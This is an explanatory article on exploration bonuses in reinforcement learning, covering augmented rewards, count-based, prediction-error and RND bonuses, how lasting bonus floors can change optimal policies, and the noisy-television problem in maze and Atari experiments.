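# Exploration bonuses that never fade and the policies they produce

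## Rewards, policies and exploration bonuses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An exploration bonus is extra reward that the agent receives for reaching unfamiliar situations. Suppose a designer puts an agent in a maze and rewards it for reaching a goal far from the entrance. The designer also gives it a small bonus for every sight it failed to predict, so that it doesn't keep circling near the entrance. The agent receives this bonus when it sees new corridors, but also when it watches a screen on one of the walls that shows a random image at every moment, which researchers call a noisy television. The agent can now collect reward by walking to the goal or by standing in front of the screen, but only walking to the goal is useful to the designer.

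### States, actions and policies

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, described in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, which in the maze might be its position and the view ahead, and chooses an action a, such as a step to the left. The environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that still affects the future. Many tasks consist of episodes, such as single plays of a game, and the agent starts again after each one.

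A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability π(a|s) of each action. The return is the total of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds about 0.37 to the return; with γ = 0.9, it adds less than 0.0001. A γ below 1 also keeps the return finite as long as the rewards are bounded, as Yuan (2022) notes in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. An optimal policy has an expected return from every state at least as high as that of any other policy. Several policies may be optimal, all with the same expected return from each state.

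Changing the reward may change which policies are optimal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. The chapter recommends rewarding the program only for winning. Adding an exploration bonus is a deliberate departure from this advice, because in some tasks the agent would otherwise hardly ever receive any reward.

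### Why random action fails when reward is rare

Every learning agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. The most basic method is ε-greedy choice, which Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that looks best so far, and otherwise it picks one at random. This works well enough when rewards are dense, because almost any stretch of random behaviour brings some feedback. But if reward comes only after one particular sequence of 20 actions, with four actions to choose from at each step, purely random choice finds that sequence about once in a trillion attempts. Until it does, the agent has no reward with which to compare the policies it has tried.

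The usual example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which the player moves between rooms full of traps and picks up keys, torches and other objects. The agent receives a reward only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, 2019). These rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and the player needs several skills at once to get past the deadly obstacles between them (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018). The first level has 24 rooms. Most earlier agents averaged a score close to zero and never saw most of those rooms (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, 2016).

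A bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it receives its first task reward. For example, the agent receives a bonus as soon as it reaches the far side of a ladder, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely. The agent then reaches that spot more often, and from there the next unseen place is a few steps away instead of hundreds.

### The augmented reward

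The reward that defines the task is the extrinsic reward, r. The exploration bonus b, or intrinsic reward, comes from a calculation that the designer adds, usually on the basis of the agent's past experience. Training then uses the augmented reward

r + λb

in place of r alone. The weight λ is an exchange rate between the task and novelty. At λ = 0.1, ten units of bonus weigh as much as one unit of extrinsic reward; at λ = 0 the agent trains on the task alone, and at a very large λ it trains on little besides novelty. A designer can hold λ fixed or change it as training goes on. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer another way to read the sum: the agent maximises its extrinsic return under the requirement that it also collect a certain amount of bonus. On that reading λ is the price attached to the requirement.

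The effect of λ depends on the scale of b. Prediction errors, for instance, vary greatly between environments and over the course of training. Burda and colleagues therefore divided their bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the returns it produced.

The extrinsic reward follows the same rule throughout training, but the bonus for entering a corridor may depend on whether the agent has been there before. If it does, the agent's position in the maze alone no longer determines the augmented reward, and the Markov condition fails unless the state also includes the agent's record of its experience. Caron and colleagues formalize this with a "hyper-state", which pairs the state of the environment with the agent's current beliefs about how the environment works.

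### The main kinds of bonus

The plainest measure of novelty is the visit count n, the number of times the agent has been in a state or taken an action in it. A common bonus is

b = β/√n,

with β a constant. The square root comes from statistics. The confidence interval around an estimated average narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus follows the agent's remaining uncertainty about the rewards and transitions at that point. Some researchers use 1/n instead.

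A designer can also restart the count at the beginning of every episode. The bonus might then be 1/√m, where m is the number of visits in the current episode. This bonus rewards the agent for covering many different places in a single episode, whether or not it saw them in earlier ones.

A prediction-error bonus needs no counts. It needs a model f that guesses the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is the size of the mistake:

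b = ½‖f(s, a) − s′‖.

The payment for unpredicted sights in the maze is a bonus of this kind.

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND), which predicts an artificial target instead of the next state. One neural network, g, has random weights that never change and converts each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network, ĝ, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that list, and the bonus is its squared error, b = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖². To check that the error measures novelty, they trained ĝ on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with varying numbers of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit ĝ had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

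Information gain is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its world works after an observation. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the unknown parameters θ of its environment and updates it with each transition. The bonus is the drop in the entropy H of that distribution, where entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

b = H[p(θ) before the transition] − H[p(θ) after it].

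Bellemare and colleagues use a close relative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the updated distribution has moved from the old one.

The entropy of the agent's actions concerns what the agent does, whatever it happens to see. For a policy π in state s it is

b = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

The entropy of a policy in state s is zero if the policy always takes the same action there and greatest if all actions are equally likely. Designers add it to the training objective of agents with random policies to keep them trying a variety of actions.

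### From curiosity to pseudo-counts

Programs that favour whatever is interesting predate all of these formulas. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) mentions Lenat's 1976 program AM, which directed its search with hand-written rules for "interestingness", and the "exploration bonus" that Sutton proposed in 1991.

In the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a controller with a world model, a network that predicts the next input from the present input and action. An earlier version had rewarded the controller whenever the model was wrong. In a partly random environment, such a controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, so the new version rewarded improvements in the model's reliability instead. The learning rule added this curiosity reward to any external reward, and the sum is an early augmented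 reward with λ = 1. Schmidhuber tested the system in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The comparison did not measure how well the agent did at any external task.

Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) ran an experiment with such a task in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had an eye, a hand and a movable marker in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cried out only if the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang, and making it cry out took 14 steps. Whenever the light or sound changed, the agent received a bonus of τ(1 − P), where τ was a constant and P was the probability its model had given the change. It also began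 to learn a reusable skill for causing the change.

Chentanez, Barto and Singh then gave extrinsic reward only for the monkey's cry. On average over 100 repetitions, the agent with the bonus learned the task much faster than an agent with extrinsic reward alone. Much of the gain came from the skills, because an agent that can already switch the light and the music has far less left to discover. The bonus affected what the agent chose to practise, but Chentanez and colleagues did not use it in the updates that shaped each skill.

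The playroom agent could recognise a state when it came back to it. An agent that learns from the pixels of a video game rarely can, because it seldom meets exactly the same frame twice. The count n is then almost always zero, and β/√n is no guide to what is new. Bellemare and colleagues solved this with a density model, which assigns a probability to each possible frame on the basis of the frames so far. Let ρ be the probability of a frame x before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on x once more. If these probabilities came from an ordinary tally, with N̂ sightings of x among n̂ frames, they would be

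ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

A frame that appeared once in ten observations has ρ = 1/10 and ρ′ = 2/11, so the formula gives a pseudo-count of 1. With a model that generalises, a frame the agent has never seen can also have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles frames the agent has seen.

Bellemare and colleagues first tried the pseudo-count, N̂, on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their policy alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero on the first crossing and then grew, on average, in proportion to the real number of crossings. It was only a fraction of that number, so a pseudo-count measures familiarity only in relative terms. They also proved, for a broad class of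 density models, that the information gain from a frame is never more than 1/N̂, which connected research on counting with research on curiosity, two lines of work that had developed separately.

The bonus was β/√(N̂ + 0.01), with β = 0.05. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms consistently within 50 million frames, and one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames. A follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), examined how much a better density model improves exploration.

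RND went further in the same game. Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Agents they trained on the bonus alone still found more than half of the rooms. Their scores rose for a while, because reaching new rooms often requires collecting objects that are worth points, such as keys. But the scores did not stay high, because an agent that gets no extrinsic reward has no reason to repeat a scoring move once it has become familiar. Montezuma's Revenge stopped being an open challenge in November 2018, when Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced a solution in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*.

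Novelty and score mostly go together in that game, but not in the maze with the screen, where a bonus that helped the agent find the goal may later give it a reason to stay away. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the optimal one, while Yuan objects that bonuses that vanish cannot sustain exploration. If the bonus never fades, its effect on the learned policy depends largely on what researchers call asymptotic consistency, that is, whether a policy that is best for the augmented reward late in training is also best, or nearly best, for the task.

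## How a lasting bonus changes the best policy

A fading bonus approaches zero for any state and action the agent keeps visiting, so late in training the augmented reward r + λb nearly equals the extrinsic reward wherever the agent still goes. A lasting bonus settles at a positive level, the bonus floor c, however often the agent returns. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) notes that a policy can have the highest augmented return at the end of training and still fall short of the highest extrinsic return. A lasting bonus has this effect if the agent can collect enough extra bonus by neglecting the task.

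### Two levers

Suppose that an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. Lever A pays 1 and lever B pays 0. Lever B stands for anything that earns a bonus but is no use for the task, such as the noisy screen in the maze. The agent knows both payoffs and always pulls the lever with the higher sum of payoff and bonus. Each lever has a bonus of 5/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has already pulled it. After trying each lever once, the agent pulls B only if

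5/√n(B) > 1 + 5/√n(A).

The right-hand side is always greater than 1, and the left-hand side falls to 1 when n(B) reaches 25. The agent therefore pulls B 25 times and never again. These pulls become rarer, with the eleventh coming after 75 pulls of A and the last after almost 59,000. They reduce the agent's total payoff by 25 units, however long it keeps playing.

Suppose B's bonus has a floor c, so that it equals c + 5/√n(B), while A's bonus still fades to zero. With c = 1.5, the sum for B stays above 1.5, but the sum for A falls to 1.5 at its hundredth pull. From then on the agent pulls B forever and earns nothing. The same eventually happens with any c above 1. With c = 0.8, the agent pulls B 625 times before stopping, and with c = 0.99 it does so 250,000 times. A floor below 1 can therefore waste many pulls, but the agent still settles on A. If both levers have the same floor, c cancels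 out of the comparison and the agent pulls B 25 times, as it did without a floor.

Even a fading bonus can temporarily distract an agent. Chen and colleagues give the example of a small map with task rewards at the top and a corridor along the bottom. At the start of training every place is new, so the agent can raise its augmented return by moving along the corridor, away from the task rewards. The corridor's bonus fades with repeated visits, but Chen and colleagues warn that the agent may meanwhile get stuck in a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves.

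### A goal that ends the episode

The agent with the levers can switch from one to the other at any time. An agent in a maze gives up all further bonus when it reaches the goal, because the episode ends there. Suppose that the goal pays R and that no other step pays any extrinsic reward. Every step before the last one pays a bonus of c, which already includes the weight λ. An agent that is d steps from the goal and walks straight to it receives c for d − 1 steps and then R, so its return is

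c(1 − γᵈ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) + γᵈ⁻¹R.

An agent that wanders for ever receives c at every step, which adds up to

c/(1 − γ).

The return from wandering minus the return from walking to the goal is

γᵈ⁻¹ × [c/(1 − γ) − R],

and this is positive whenever

c > (1 − γ)R.

The distance d affects the size of the difference but not its sign. This can be seen from an agent right beside the goal, which can take R now or wait one step and take it then. Waiting earns c but lowers the discounted value of R by (1 − γ)R, because the reward arrives one step later. If c is larger than this loss, the same is true at every later step, so the agent keeps waiting and never enters the goal.

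With γ = 0.99, a floor above 1% of the goal reward is enough to make wandering for ever better than reaching the goal. For example, if R = 1 and c = 0.02, wandering for ever has a return of 2. Walking straight to the goal has a return of 1 from the next square, 1.09 from 10 steps away and 1.63 from 100 steps away, so the agent does better the longer it takes. With γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to 0.1% of the goal reward. Tasks with rewards hundreds of steps away most need a bonus, but they also call for a γ close to 1, which lowers the threshold.

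A penalty for each step raises the threshold. If the penalty is k, wandering for ever beats reaching the goal only when c > k + (1 − γ)R. In *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration*, Yu, Burgess and colleagues (2023) ran some of their tests in grid worlds with a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 0 for reaching the goal. An agent there would have a reason to avoid the goal only if the floor c exceeded 1.

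A time limit mostly hides the problem. Suppose every episode ends after at most T steps. If c is above (1 − γ)R, each step of delay is still worthwhile, so an agent that knows how many steps remain does best by loitering and entering the goal on the last permitted step. A designer who measured only how often the agent reached the goal would see a 100% success rate. Without discounting (γ = 1), every positive floor produces this behaviour.

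### The most that a bonus can cost

A continuing task is one that never ends, such as keeping a machine in balance. In a continuing task there is a general limit on how much extrinsic return a bonus can cost. Take a moment so late in training that the bonus hardly changes any more, and let b_min and b_max be its smallest and largest values over all states and actions. A policy that is best for the augmented reward then loses at most

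λ(b_max − b_min)/(1 − γ)

of extrinsic return compared with the best policy for the task.

The proof takes a few lines. Let J(π) be the expected extrinsic return of a policy π, and let B(π) be the expected discounted total of the bonuses it collects. Let π* be a policy that is best for the extrinsic reward and π′ a policy that is best for the augmented reward. No policy has a higher augmented return than π′, so

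J(π′) + λB(π′) ≥ J(π*) + λB(π*),

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ λ[B(π′) − B(π*)].

Every policy collects a bonus between b_min and b_max at each step, so B lies between b_min/(1 − γ) and b_max/(1 − γ). Two policies can therefore differ in B by at most (b_max − b_min)/(1 − γ), which gives the bound.

With λ = 0.1, bonuses between 0.2 and 0.5, and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 3. If the best policy earns 1 at every step, its return is 100, and a loss of 3 is small. But if it earns 1 only once every 100 steps, its return is at most about 1.6, so the agent could lose all of it and still be within the bound. The two-lever example also shows that no smaller bound of this form holds in general. Pulling B forever loses 1/(1 − γ), and the bound for a floor of c on B alone is c/(1 − γ), which is almost the same when c is just above 1.

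The bound depends on the difference between the largest and smallest bonus, not their level. A floor c that is the same everywhere adds λc/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking doesn't change.

Yu and colleagues describe a bonus that settles to such an equal floor. It uses the successor representation, a table with a row and a column for every state. Each entry is the expected discounted number of future visits to the column's state by an agent that starts in the row's state. The table begins with zeros, and its rows fill up as the agent gains experience. The bonus in a state is 1 divided by the sum of that state's row, so it starts high and falls with repeated visits, much like a count-based bonus. But the agent is always in some state, so in a continuing task every row must in the end add up to

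1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and the bonus settles at 1 − γ in every state. With γ = 0.95, that is a floor of 0.05.

A bonus that becomes the same everywhere no longer directs the agent. Yu and colleagues call this "asymptotic uniformity" and regard it as a defect. They use a bonus that stays uneven even when the table is complete. Because it stays uneven, it can keep guiding exploration, but it can also keep changing which policy is best.

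An equal floor can change the best policy when episodes can end. In the goal task, every step before the last earned the same c, and wandering was still the better policy. The end of an episode is equivalent to a state that the agent can never leave, with no reward and no bonus, so b_min is 0 and the bound rises to λb_max/(1 − γ). If every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does, the floor cancels out again. If the bonus is negative, it acts as a constant penalty for each step and gives the agent a reason to end the episode as early as it can, even by failing.

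The bound describes the worst case, and an uneven bonus often does no harm. *AdaMemento* (2024), which describes a method with a bonus derived from the errors of trained networks, gives a condition under which the best action in every state stays the same. In each state, the return from the best action exceeds the return from the second-best by some margin, assuming optimal behavior afterwards. If the weighted bonus lies between 0 and (1 − γ) times the smallest of these margins, it can raise the return from any action by no more than that smallest margin, which is too little for an inferior action to overtake the best one.

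This condition is much stricter than necessary. With the levers, the margin between A and B is 1, so for γ = 0.99 the condition permits a bonus of at most 0.01, although any floor below 1 would leave A the better choice. *AdaMemento* also assumes, without proof, that the bonus eventually becomes this small. Its reason is that training reduces the networks' errors, but training cannot remove errors caused by randomness in the environment.

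A bonus of any size is harmless if the agent can collect more of it only by doing the task better. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a task in which an agent must reproduce a dictated sequence of k symbols. The bonus may be any non-negative function of what the agent has observed so far. An agent that gets more symbols right makes all the observations that a less accurate agent makes, and more, so it collects at least as much bonus. The same policies are therefore best with and without the bonus, for every λ. For the sparse-reward version of the task, the proof also requires γ > (k − 1)/k, which is 0.9 for a sequence of ten symbols.

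The inequality in the middle of the proof also gives designers something to measure. If the bonus is never negative, neither is B(π*), and therefore

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ λB(π′).

The loss is at most the weighted bonus that the trained policy still collects. A large bonus somewhere the agent no longer goes does not count. With the fading bonus, for example, the agent stopped pulling lever B after 25 pulls, so B's bonus stayed at 1 but the agent no longer collected it. If an agent has found the best policy for the augmented reward and collects almost no bonus, it must be doing the task almost as well as possible. A large late bonus does not prove that anything is wrong, because the agent may be collecting it on the way to the goal.

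### Three meanings of asymptotic consistency

The term "asymptotic consistency" has no standard definition for exploration bonuses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, use it for a bonus that tends to zero. They criticize an earlier type of bonus, which pays the agent for the difference between a network's representations of two successive states. Opening a door or picking up a key changes the representation a great deal, and it does so just as much after the network has finished learning. The agent can therefore collect this bonus again and again. Zhang and colleagues call such bonuses asymptotically inconsistent and propose

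b = max(1/n(s′) − 1/n(s), 0),

where n(s) and n(s′) are the visit counts of the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. This bonus pays for stepping from familiar ground onto unfamiliar ground, and it disappears when both counts are large.

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues write that the final policy under an inconsistent bonus "does not necessarily maximize" extrinsic reward. They omit "necessarily" later in the paper and in the 2021 version, *NovelD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues). Only the first wording is correct, because a floor below 1 on lever B leaves the best policy unchanged. Caron and colleagues do not use the term "inconsistent", but they want a bonus with which the augmented problem "aligns back with the original underlying MDP [Markov decision process] asymptotically".

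These descriptions mix a property of the bonus with properties of the policies that result from it. Three properties are worth separating:

- Fading: the bonus tends to zero as the visit count grows.
- Coherence: late in training, every policy that is best for the augmented reward has an extrinsic return within ε of the best possible, where ε is a small tolerance.
- Success in learning: the agent itself ends up with an extrinsic return close to the best possible.

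Whether a bonus has changed the best policy is a question of coherence, a term from *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024). The paper calls a training objective ε-coherent if the policy that maximises it loses no more than ε of extrinsic return, and it applies this test at any point in training.

Fading leads to coherence as long as the agent keeps following the best policy for the augmented reward. The bonus then disappears from every state and action the agent continues to visit, so B(π′) and the loss both tend to zero. Several researchers have proved that particular bonuses fade in this way.

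Coherence does not require fading. An equal floor in a continuing task never fades, yet it leaves the best policies exactly as they were. It is the simplest case of potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward equals the discounted change in a score that the designer gives to each state. If every state has the score −c/(1 − γ), the discounted change is

−γc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) = c.

Bolland and colleagues restate a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that only potential-based extra rewards achieve coherence with ε = 0 in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Other bonuses can be coherent in a particular environment, as with the dictated sequence, but not in all of them.

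### A proof of consistency for tasks written in logic

Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, prove a result about coherence that they call "Consistency". Linear temporal logic is a formal language for instructions about what must happen over time. In one of their examples, a farming robot must repeatedly visit the first and third of three fields without ever entering the second. A standard procedure translates the instruction into an automaton, a diagram of stages that tracks the robot's progress. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an "accepting" stage, for instance after the robot has visited both required fields, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ applies only at accepting stages, rather than at every step as usual, so taking a longer route to a reward does not reduce its value.

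Because this reward is rare, Bagatella and colleagues estimate a value V for each stage of the automaton and add a bonus for moving from stage q to stage q′:

γ(q′)V(q′) − V(q),

where γ(q′) is γ if q′ is an accepting stage and 1 if it is not. The bonus is usually positive when the agent makes progress and negative when it falls back. In the discounted total, the value of each stage along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Two terms are left over. One depends only on the starting stage, which no policy can change. The other is the value of the latest stage multiplied by Γ, the product of all discount factors so far. The proposition is that any policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it, provided that Γ tends to zero under that policy.

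Γ tends to zero exactly when the agent keeps returning to accepting stages for ever, which means it is carrying out the instruction. With γ = 0.99, a thousand returns bring Γ below 0.0001. Γ may not tend to zero in an environment with chance events, if bad luck can put the automaton into a stage from which there is no way back. It also doesn't tend to zero for most untrained agents, but the bonus then gives them useful guidance. If the agent never reaches an accepting stage, Γ remains 1 and the extrinsic reward remains 0, so the augmented return depends only on the value of the stage where the agent ends up. An accepting stage has the highest value, so the bonus directs the agent towards it. Bagatella and colleagues conclude that a policy trained this way "preserves its asymptotic optimality".

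The bonus in this result does not have to fade. The agent can keep receiving positive and negative amounts as it moves between stages, and the best policy stays the same because these amounts cancel out.

### Why the right best policy is not enough

The same method shows that coherence does not ensure that the agent learns. To calculate the values V, the designer needs the probabilities of moving from one stage to another. If the designer estimates them from the agent's own movements, an untrained agent may never have reached an accepting stage, which makes every V and every bonus zero. The proposition still holds, but the agent learns nothing. Bagatella and colleagues avoid this by assuming at the start that the agent is equally likely to move to any neighbouring stage, then correcting the assumption as experience accumulates. They point out that the proposition does not measure how the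 choice of probabilities affects how efficiently the agent learns.

With no bonus, the best policy for the augmented reward is also the best policy for the task. But where reward is rare, the agent may never find that policy. The same can happen when a bonus fades before the agent reaches the goal.

An agent can also learn successfully without coherence. Suppose the agent in the maze learns the way to the goal before it has seen the noisy screen, and its learning algorithm makes only small changes to its policy. It may keep walking to the goal for the rest of its training, even though standing in front of the screen would give it a higher augmented return. Its good performance then depends on never discovering the screen.

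The second property that Bolland and colleagues describe is pseudoconcavity. An objective is pseudoconcave if it has a single maximum and no other point where its slope is zero. Under some technical conditions, an algorithm that always moves uphill on such an objective cannot get stuck before it reaches the maximum. If the objective is also coherent, the policy at that maximum is within ε of the best. The extrinsic return is often not pseudoconcave, especially in environments with many locally optimal policies, and an exploration bonus can smooth out the lesser maxima. But a bonus that changes the objective's shape may also move its maximum, so Bolland and colleagues see a trade-off between pseudoconcavity and coherence. They argue that potential-based rewards cannot resolve it because they don't change the objective's shape.

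Mathematicians can prove success in learning directly for some idealised agents. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) analyses an agent that never stops exploring. It explores in phases, and a phase that begins at step t lasts for log t steps. Because of discounting, rewards more than h steps ahead hardly affect the return, where

h = log(ε/4)/log γ,

rounded up. In some phase the agent happens to follow the truly best policy for h steps in a row. If it had been relying on a mistaken model of its environment that made this policy look poor, its observations would now contradict the model. The agent thus comes to act on models whose best policies are also nearly best in the real environment. The argument uses phases of at least h steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, h is 368, and (taking natural logarithms) a phase becomes that long only after about 10¹⁶⁰ steps.

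## Why some bonuses never reach zero

Whether a bonus fades depends on what it measures. A bonus for unfamiliar or poorly understood situations shrinks as the agent gains experience, but a bonus for surprise, variety or control may stay positive however much the agent knows. The table shows what happens to each kind when the agent keeps returning to the same situation. It includes empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions influence what it observes next.

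| Bonus | Limit after endless visits | What can keep it positive |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count, β/√n | Zero for each state | A supply of new states |
| Count within an episode, 1/√m | None: it returns to 1 in every episode | The reset of the count |
| Prediction error | The randomness of the outcome | Chance, hidden information, a weak model |
| RND | Zero in principle | Endless new images, limited capacity, forgetting |
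| Information gain | Zero | Beliefs that never settle |
| Entropy of actions | Whatever the policy's randomness earns | Any policy that varies its actions |
| Empowerment | The agent's degree of control | Controls that keep working |

### Visit counts

A bonus of β/√n falls to a tenth of β by the hundredth visit to a state and to a hundredth of β by the ten-thousandth. It shrinks only if the agent returns to the same state, which seldom happens when the agent learns from pixels. If every observation is new, the agent receives the full β at every step.

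Suppose the screen in the maze shows one of ten pictures at random. After 10,000 steps in front of it, the agent has seen each picture about 1,000 times, and the bonus is down to about 3% of β. But if the screen shows 100 pixels, each black or white at random, there are about 10³⁰ possible pictures. The agent will practically never see the same one twice, so the bonus doesn't fall. In small grid worlds, by contrast, agents with count-based bonuses reliably avoid noisy televisions, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021).

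With pseudo-counts, whether the bonus for random pictures fades depends on the density model. A model that learns only how often each pixel is white soon treats all random pictures as alike. After 10,000 pictures, it gives any new one a pseudo-count of about 100, so the bonus is a tenth of β. A model that memorises whole pictures gives each new one a pseudo-count near zero, so the bonus stays high.

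A bonus based on visit counts does not fade across episodes if the counts restart with each one. If the bonus is 1/√m, where m is the number of visits to a place in the current episode, an agent that reaches 50 different places receives a total of at least 50, whether in its first episode or its millionth. Some designers want the bonus to renew this way.

### Prediction error and the coin flip

Suppose the agent has to predict a pixel that is 0 or 1 according to a fair coin flip. If it predicts the value q, its expected squared error is

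½q² + ½(1 − q)² = ¼ + (q − ½)².

The best prediction for a fair coin flip is q = ½, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25. More experience cannot reduce this error, because even an agent that knows the coin's exact odds can't tell how it will land. The bonus therefore has a floor of 0.25, which the agent collects for every flip it watches. The unsquared bonus ½‖f(s, a) − s′‖ also averages 0.25 for this coin, whatever the agent predicts between 0 and 1.

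If a pixel is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the floor for the expected squared error is p(1 − p). This is largest for a fair coin and zero if the outcome is certain. The floors of independent pixels add up, so a screen of 100 fair-coin pixels has a floor of 25.

Some researchers instead use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome. On average, it cannot fall below the entropy of the outcome, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that even with infinite experience, this bonus converges to the entropy of the next state given the current state and action.

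Prediction error can also persist when nothing in the environment is random. A face-down card has a fixed value, but an agent that cannot see the card keeps making errors when predicting it. Errors also persist when the agent's model is too simple for its environment, or when the learning algorithm fails to find the best model.

### The noisy television in experiments

Schmidhuber described the attraction to randomness in 1991. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested it by putting a noisy television in a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

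Burda and colleagues then added the television, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. Either the television's bonus was too small to outweigh the goal, or these agents never discovered how large the bonus was. The learning curves alone don't show which explanation is correct.

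The agents in the maze predicted features rather than raw pixels. Features are shorter descriptions of an image that a neural network produces. Some agents used inverse-dynamics features, which a network learns by predicting which action led from one image to the next. These features tend to exclude anything the agent cannot influence, such as static on a screen that is always on. But the agent in the maze held the remote control, so the picture depended partly on its actions, and the network could not simply drop it from the features.

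*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses "state noise" for static on a screen that is always on, and "action-triggered noise" for a picture that changes at the press of a button. It describes robust exploration near noisy televisions as an open problem.

In October 2018, in the paper that introduced RND, Burda and colleagues reported an unintended case of the noisy-TV problem. They compared RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the features of the next frame. In their version of Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. By the end of training, the agent with the prediction-error bonus was moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it could not know whether one more step would carry it into the other room, and the two rooms look entirely different. The prediction error persisted for the same reason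 as with the coin-flip pixel, except that the random outcome changed the whole room on screen instead of one pixel.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus never fell below a positive minimum, and the agent found a place where it could keep collecting that minimum without making progress. Its final mean score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus and 8,152 for the RND agent. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two other games, Private Eye and Pitfall!. The same kind of bonus helped greatly in a fourth game, Venture, where the final mean score was 1,712 with it and 0 without any bonus.

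### Why the RND bonus can stay up

In RND, the trained network ĝ has to match the output of the fixed network g on an image the agent has already received, rather than predict the next image. The coin-flip pixel produces only two possible images, and g always gives the same list of numbers for each. ĝ can learn both lists, so the bonus can fall to zero even though the flip remains unpredictable.

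Burda and colleagues name four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the target, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first indicates novelty. RND removes the second because its target network g is fixed, and it removes the third if the predictor ĝ is at least as flexible as g. Imperfect training can still cause error.

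The RND bonus often does fade in practice. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback, since the signal disappears once ĝ has adapted well enough. But the bonus can persist when, for example, a screen of random pixels keeps producing images that ĝ has never trained on. If ĝ were an exact copy of g, it would have no error on these images or on an undiscovered room, and RND would be useless. RND works because ordinary training makes ĝ accurate on images like those it has trained on and inaccurate elsewhere. Jarrett and colleagues warn that if noise is diffuse enough, the network may never learn the function well, and the agent may still get stuck.

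Forgetting can even make the bonus rise. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, trained an RND agent on the Atari game Jamesbond, in which every episode starts with the same image. The bonus for this image kept increasing during training because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something else. As the agent got better at the game, it survived longer, so ĝ trained on more images before it saw the first one again. Hwang and colleagues add that large and varied environments require a larger network to remember what the agent has seen.

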